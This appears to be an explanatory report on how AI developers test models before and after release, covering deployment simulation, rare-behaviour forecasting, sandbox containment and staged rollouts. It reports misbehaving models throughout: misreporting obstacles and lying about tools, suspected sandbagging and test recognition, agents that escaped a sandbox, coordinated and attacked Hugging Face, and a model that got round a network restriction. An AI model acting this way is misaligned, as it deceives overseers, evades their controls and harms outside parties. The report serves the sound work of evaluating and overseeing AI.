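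The reason for stopping was therefore the model's behaviour, not a new level of capability. Outsiders can't tell how strict the bar was, because Jain described it in words and gave no pass mark. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, but outsiders can't check without figures for both models on the same test.

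### Better tools and more attempts

A test before release measures what testers could get out of a model with their own tools, in the time they had. Users may do better later, simply by trying more often. The UK AI Security Institute gave an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten runs at a simulated network that it had to break into. It finished 3 of them. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

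1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

A 30% success rate would offer little reassurance if the attacker could keep trying, although a real network's defenders might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out.

Better prompts, tools and further training can also raise the success rate of each attempt. Testers can't be sure how much of a model's ability they failed to draw out, but they can compare their results with those of other testers. OpenAI's high-level biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed a slight decline, and its harder biology tests showed a small gain. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements in the same model. The two may have used different tasks, so differences in prompts, tools or training may not explain the gap. Mowshowitz suspects sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test. Someone who saw only OpenAI's results would have thought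 that little had changed.

### The tested version and the released version

Developers keep changing a model while others test it. When the UK institute tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview on the same simulated network, the model finished 6 of 10 runs, twice the first checkpoint's success rate. Anyone who had planned safeguards around the first checkpoint would have underestimated how often the later one succeeded.

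Ten runs are too few, however, to show that the later checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes were divided between them at random, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6, in either direction, would occur about 37% of the time. The example shows why testers need to retest, but it is weak evidence about how much the model improved.

Testers may also switch safeguards off. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web reported in September that, in one simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the right way to find out what a model might do if the filters failed, but it doesn't estimate how often the released product, which has the filters, would do the same.

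Fixing a fault also changes the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted when it would refuse high-risk requests. The adjustment presumably made the product safer, but any earlier results came from a slightly different model.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. Evaluation awareness can therefore make test results too favourable or too harsh, and the score alone doesn't show which.

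Take the favourable case. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. Let m be its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises nothing. The rate that testers observe is then:

observed rate = (1 − r) × m

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor recognises 90% of tests and also scores 1%, it misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise. That is twice the first model's rate, although testers would report the same result for both.

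GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that the developers are losing ground. The formula shows how he could be right, but signs of awareness don't prove that a model changed its behaviour. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

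Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is less pessimistic. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat at tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes methods beyond fixed tests. The company monitors models during training and use, has auditors search for hidden faults, and replays internal traffic, which resembles real work more closely than an invented scenario does.

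### Missing users and surroundings

Even a model that never recognised a test would be working in conditions its testers had chosen. The UK institute's simulation of accidental internet access showed how much a few words in the instructions can matter.

To estimate a single rate of attack for real use, a company would need to know how often users give each kind of instruction, which it can learn only from real use. In that simulation, Astra's rate of attack was 12% when the instructions didn't mention the internet and 0.4% when they excluded it. If those rates carried over to real work, the overall rate would be about 1.6% with a tenth of users leaving the internet unmentioned and the rest excluding it, and 6.2% with half leaving it unmentioned. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem grows as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then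 to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

### Margins, retests and final versions

Developers can guard against gains in capability after release by acting before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. If they expect better tools to raise a success rate by 20 percentage points and think 50% would be dangerous, they would add safeguards at 30%. The margin must also allow for chance. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model may already be past the danger point. A margin won't help with harms that nobody has tested for, because there is no score to apply it to.

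Retesting at fixed intervals catches gradual gains. Anthropic uses a cycle of three to six months. OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports to European regulators on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. These triggers matter because fixed intervals can be too long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a test every three months could have missed the entire period when the first model was the company's flagship. Even with triggers, someone has to notice that the system has changed enough to need another test.

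Testing the final version removes doubt about which model the results describe. But that version may exist for only a few days before launch, which is one reason outside testers have to hurry. A company could freeze the model for a month to give SecureBio its 20 business days, but this would delay the launch. The company would still know nothing about the first month of real use, and if it changed the model's tools or filters after launch, the results would again describe an older version.

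### Why testing needs a gate of its own

Tests can themselves cause harm. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR reviewed the incident and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged messages beforehand. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. The damage therefore came from agents pursuing a good result in a test, not from an outsider misusing a product, and a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

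OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and large RL runs and had not covered all training and other model activity involving tools. It also concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. After the incident it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided separately whether each piece of work could safely resume. OpenAI estimates that monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

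OpenAI later replayed the record of the July incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the test favored the system because OpenAI had expanded it in response to the same incident.

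A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training got around a network restriction and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had announced that staff should pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that category, the response failed even though detection worked. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that ends a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, although someone still has to give the order.

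A gate before testing requires the developer to decide how much containment a model needs before running the test that would show how dangerous it is. The developer can only judge from earlier models, smaller runs and early checkpoints, and assume the worse case when that evidence leaves doubt, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

### Do outside findings change decisions?

The best evidence on the influence of outside evaluators comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). Stephen Casper and his co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 179 of the findings as significant risks and looked for a public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. To count, a response had to be specific, proportionate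 to the risk and explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a broader set of 211 adverse findings, but only one led to binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented company response, so it would include faults that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Documented responses, meanwhile, may not have worked. The figures are strong evidence that outsiders usually can't see whether a warning changed anything, but much weaker evidence about what happened inside the companies. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle whether outside warnings change what companies do, because OpenAI attributed it to internal tests.

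Longer access might give outsiders more influence. In September Anthropic announced a partnership in which staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic that involves promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms, which NPR identified as a potential conflict of interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators too, but critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the evaluators, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.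 OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

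## How well do results before release forecast behaviour after it?

Test results can guide a release decision only if they carry over to real use. A developer can check this by recording a forecast before release and comparing it with what happens afterwards. The most detailed public attempt appears to be OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compares forecasts of how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave with how often they did. Most forecasts were close. But GPT-5.4 was the only model whose forecasts the team finalised before looking at the outcomes, and those forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates of misbehaviour would not change.

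### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the model in service and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased candidate writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
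4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading prompt for each kind and records the share of replies that the grader marks. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Here r(X → Y) is the rate of some misbehaviour when model X continues conversations that users had with model Y, and r(X) is the rate in X's own real use. GPT-5.4's predecessor in the study was GPT-5.2, so the forecast is r(5.4 → 5.2) and the outcome is r(5.4). The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message responded to the old model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

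The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment and encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing a search result. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data. It excludes business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to ordinary chat.

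The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing test of adversarial prompts, a set of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. This test covers nine of the harmful-content categories. The other forecast was that each rate would be the same as for the previous model.

### Which faults will become more common?

Williams and colleagues forecast whether a fault would become more or less common by comparing its simulated rate in the old model with its simulated rate in the candidate. Over three launches, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while adversarial prompts predicted the direction of 7 (54%).

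This gap comes from only five cases in which one method was right and the other wrong. Three concern extremism. No model had failed any of the adversarial prompts on that subject, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7 of 10. Only 4 of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted all four correctly. The other nine came from earlier launches, which the team analysed in retrospect.

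A forecast can also be right about the direction of a change but off on its size. The simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6.

### How close were the rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would have been either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

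These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are common and others rare in every model. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 would have worked nearly as well. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

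The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Category | No-change forecast (GPT-5.2's rate) | Simulation forecast | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
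| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The simulation anticipated that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But it forecast calculator hacking at about one twenty-first of its actual rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

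Before looking at the outcomes, the team had registered a statistical test of whether the simulation beat the no-change forecast. The test scores a forecast p for a category that appeared K times in N replies as follows:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The loss is larger when the forecast made the outcome look less likely. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Common categories affect this score most. The simulation's advantage on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its disadvantage on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the rest of the gap. The team calculated that if the sign of each category's difference in loss were random, the average difference would be at least as favourable to the simulation 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that the simulation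 was better.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat it in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation's record on large changes is a strength if a developer mainly wants warning of them. But looking only at those 11 categories favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast was by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. Nobody knows which categories these will be when the decision is made.

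### Were these forecasts made before release?

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which it says was before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, then found and corrected mistakes in both comparison forecasts. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

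| Version | p-value against no change | p-value against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April, before the team saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts with corrected comparisons | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts were outcome-blinded, so the team fixed them before looking at the results they would be scored against. This protects against the most obvious form of hindsight, adjusting a method until it matches the answer. But the measurement period had ended on 26 March, so for almost four weeks the blinding depended on the team not looking at the results. By April the team could also have learned a lot about GPT-5.4 from six weeks of public use, and such knowledge can influence which improvements seem worth making.

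Only the first version of the forecast is evidence of foresight at the time of release. The forecasts registered on 20 April are evidence that the method can predict data its users haven't seen, but they can't show what OpenAI knew at a gate in early March. The first version did not do significantly better than either comparison at the usual 5% threshold. Its timing is also slightly unclear. The measurement period was supposed to start seven days after launch and started on 12 March, which implies a launch on 5 March, a day before the first version was registered. Time zones may explain the difference.

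The final comparison with adversarial prompts falls just below the 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% figure and the locked-in forecasts but left out the failed test against the no-change forecast.

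### Where did the errors come from?

A simulated rate can be wrong because the simulation is unfaithful, for example if a search tool behaves differently from the one in the real product. It can also be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could separate these causes by running it again on conversations that users had actually had with it:

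r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast's total error. In the first bracket, the same model runs in the same simulation on two sets of conversations, so any difference comes from the change in traffic. In the second bracket, the model and the traffic are the same, so any difference comes from the simulation.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly faithful, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software but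 can't control its users. However, the 2.5 comes from a single transition between two fairly similar models, and a model with new abilities could change users' requests much more.

A developer can partly check a forecast's accuracy before release by simulating the old model on that model's own traffic and comparing the simulated rates with those recorded in real use. It can also compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate. If the simulation makes both rates 30% too low, the ratio between them is still right. Using more recent conversations may also help, because rates often changed more from week to week under one model than between successive models. However, OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks.

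### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for ordinary evaluations. Its explanations suggested it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

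The team also measured how often the model reasoned in writing about how it was being overseen or graded. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of alignment tests.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice the change of style. The results therefore don't show whether future candidate models would recognise the simulation.

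### Simulating the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files, run programs and contact other services. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the simulation was meant to predict. The team therefore had another language model simulate the response to each tool call. This tool simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

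The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A separate model compared one real and one simulated continuation and had to identify the real one. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With everything available, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the simulated sessions looked realistic to one model, though OpenAI had tuned the simulator against that kind of judge.

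OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports using this method before release. GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all the problems were minor. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use only, since outside customers give coding agents different work.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside evaluators can't run the main version of the method because they don't have OpenAI's logs. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

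The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The team's WildChat predictions of which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a fault that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but much too coarse to detect a doubling. For six categories closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool returned, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the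 sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles long tasks that use tools.

External evaluators usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The grader needs the reasoning more for some faults than for others. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

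Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults such as poor refusals. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Because the other developers' rates of misalignment in real use are private, the study can't show that WildChat results forecast them.

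### Forecasting from the worst cases

Deployment Simulation can only count behaviour that appears in its sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast behaviour that had not yet appeared.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first attempt may get dangerous instructions on the ten-thousandth. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the behaviour being tested for. Testers can estimate p even when every reply they have seen is harmless, because they can calculate how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer.

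The risk in a large deployment comes mostly from the few prompts with the highest p. The method takes the ten highest values in a test and converts each into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then plots these scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggests that the top of this plot should be close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

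Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts. The top 1% have a p of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend is a straight line, each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of about 2.67, or a chance of one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of about 1.78, or one in 60. Testers who never saw the model misbehave could therefore forecast that, among 100,000 prompts, at least one would probably make it misbehave about once in 60 attempts.

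To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models tested, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt came that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

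For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of extending the tail. But ten data points are a small basis for any forecast, and a different sample of prompts can change the line considerably.

The "deployments" in this study were larger samples from the same source, so the study tests only a change of scale. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply with a telltale keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

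*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell et al., 2026) presents a later method for measuring such small probabilities without millions of attempts. The method alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies often enough to study. To estimate the original model's risk, it then weights each reply by how likely the original model would have been to write it, a technique called importance sampling.

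### Has anyone repeated the result?

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication of Deployment Simulation or a comparable check against real traffic. The study by Jones and colleagues is the nearest equivalent from another developer, but it involved no real users. An independent replication would need another company's logs or access to OpenAI's.

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts but has not always been able to check them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation had changed so much since GPT-5.5 that comparing that model's forecasts with its real rates would be unfair. The first launch after the study therefore lacked the fifth step, which turns a forecast into evidence. OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping the old graders and software to run on the new traffic.

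The same system card also reports a more faithful simulation. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Astra produced about half as many serious alerts as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result compares two models in a simulation and doesn't show how either behaved after release.

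### What neither method can forecast

Neither method can reliably forecast a new kind of rare failure. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. Jones and colleagues' method can extrapolate to rarer behaviour, but only behaviour that someone has already thought to measure.

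There is little evidence on whether testing before release reveals new kinds of misbehaviour, even common ones. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they checked after they knew about the problem, and this is the only example. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The team could be confident of finding a new fault only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 1 in 35,000, assuming the audit never misses a fault that appears ten times or more.

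Both methods also assume that future requests will resemble past ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that replayed records of agents' work reflect how the tasks in them were selected. People who thought GPT-5.2 couldn't handle a task didn't give it that task, so its logs contain no examples of the task for a better model to attempt. Attackers change their prompts when they find a weakness, and new tools allow requests that weren't possible before. Newer logs and longer extrapolations don't solve this, because the missing conversations haven't happened yet.

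Finally, both methods judge what a model writes or does within a conversation, so they can miss harm that happens outside it. For example, graders may pass every essay a chatbot writes for a thousand students, even if relying on those essays stops the students from learning to write.

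## How is a limited release used as a stage of evaluation?

In a limited release, real people use a new system while its developer can still narrow access or withdraw it. The developer sees how people use the system, which replaying old conversations can't show because people ask different things once they know what a new system can do. How useful the release is as an evaluation depends on who the first users are, how much they use the system, and whether their findings can still change the decision to widen access.

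### Forms of limited release

The most cautious form of limited release is a silent trial, or shadow trial, in which the system runs on live cases and staff record its outputs but don't act on them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026) places silent trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts at the end of product development, before broad deployment. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao et al., 2026) lists what a hospital could record in a silent trial: which tools the system would have called, whether its data arrived complete, which safety checks were triggered, and how often its outputs differed from clinicians' judgments. Such a trial could reveal problems that a test on historical records might miss, such as blood results reaching the live system three hours late.

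In a silent trial, the system's output also can't affect the outcome. If nobody sees a sepsis alert, it can't change the patient's treatment, so researchers can compare the alert with what happened to the patient. For the same reason, a silent trial can't show whether doctors would ignore the alerts or trust them too much. Xu and colleagues propose silent trials but report no results from one, and they say that success in one doesn't by itself justify live use. Silent trials are harder to use with agents, because if an agent can't carry out its first action, researchers have to guess the effects of that action to test its later steps.

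Named testers are people or organisations that the developer picks to use the system for their own work. They may have weeks with the system, while outside evaluators often have only days before a release. They also bring their own software and data, which the developer could not easily copy, and they can explain why a result was wrong.

A developer can also run a canary release, which sends a small share of its traffic to the new version. If the users who get it are chosen at random, everyone else serves as a comparison group over the same period. For example, if complaints double in both groups during the week of an election, the new version is probably not the cause. This form of limited release gives the best estimate of how ordinary users will fare, but the users who get the new version bear a risk they may not have chosen.

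Finally, a developer can release a system to everyone but restrict some features. The developer then learns about the permitted features at full scale, but all it learns about the restricted ones is how often people ask for them and how they try to get around the restrictions.

Any short trial that involves users mostly measures how beginners use the system. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend allowing for a learning curve before broad deployment. They also note that people's prompts and expectations keep changing as they gain experience, so even a random share of traffic in the first week may not represent use in the sixth month.

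### How many uses does it take?

Suppose that n independent uses produce no harmful event. If the true rate of such events is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

| Uses without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one event if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
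|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a more than 90% chance of not appearing in a limited release of 10,000 uses. If the developer then opened the system to 10 million uses a day, it could expect about 100 cases on the first day. The form of the release determines how quickly uses accumulate. On a service with 10 million uses a day, a release to 1% of traffic provides 300,000 uses in three days, while 50 testers who each use the system 20 times a day would take 300 days to reach that number.

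The rule assumes that uses are independent, which isn't true if some people's work always triggers the fault and other people's never does. In that case, 10,000 uses by 50 testers count as only 50 observations, and if the fault never appears, it probably affects fewer than about 6% of people like them. The rule also assumes that someone notices every event. If monitoring catches half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 600,000 uses. One event during the stage raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

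The best-known use of this arithmetic is for self-driving cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

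*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adds two complications. Evidence from before the road test can greatly lower or raise the required mileage, to 69 million miles for an assessor with strong prior confidence in the design or 476 million for one with little. And if a car kills someone, its maker will probably redesign it, which could make the miles already driven obsolete. AI developers face this problem more often, since they may update a model or its filters several times during a stage.

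For most AI systems, a limited release can reveal faults that are fairly common in real use but absent from tests. It can't rule out rare catastrophes unless it is very large.

### Looking at the results more than once

A team running a limited release will probably check its results every day, and the checks themselves can mislead. Suppose the new version is no worse than the old one. The team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data comes in, and it will halt the rollout if any test is positive. Its chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%. (Five unrelated tests would give 23%, but each look here includes the data from earlier looks.)

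Group-sequential limits correct this by applying a stricter threshold at each look, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole stage at 5%. The table shows two standard sets of limits for five equally spaced looks. The team halts if the p-value at a look falls below the limit for that look.

| Look | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
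| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

O'Brien–Fleming limits make it very hard to stop early but leave the final test almost as sensitive as if the data were tested only once. Pocock limits make early stopping easier, which may suit a team mainly worried about harm to the first users. Both require the team to plan its interim checks of the data in advance.

Always-valid tests remove that requirement, so the team can check the results after every use and stop at any time. In one version, the team keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the old system drew complaints in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and the team wants to know if the new system has doubled that rate. After each use, the team multiplies the score by the probability of the result at the doubled rate divided by its probability at the old rate. A complaint multiplies the score by 2. A use without a complaint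 multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, which lowers it by about 0.1%. If the new system is no worse than the old one, the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

After 5,000 uses, the old rate would give about 5 complaints on average. With 11 complaints the score is about 14, and with 12 it is about 28, so the twelfth complaint sets off the alarm. A team that had committed to checking only once, after 5,000 uses, would have needed only 10 complaints. The alarm requires two more because it allows the team to check at any time.

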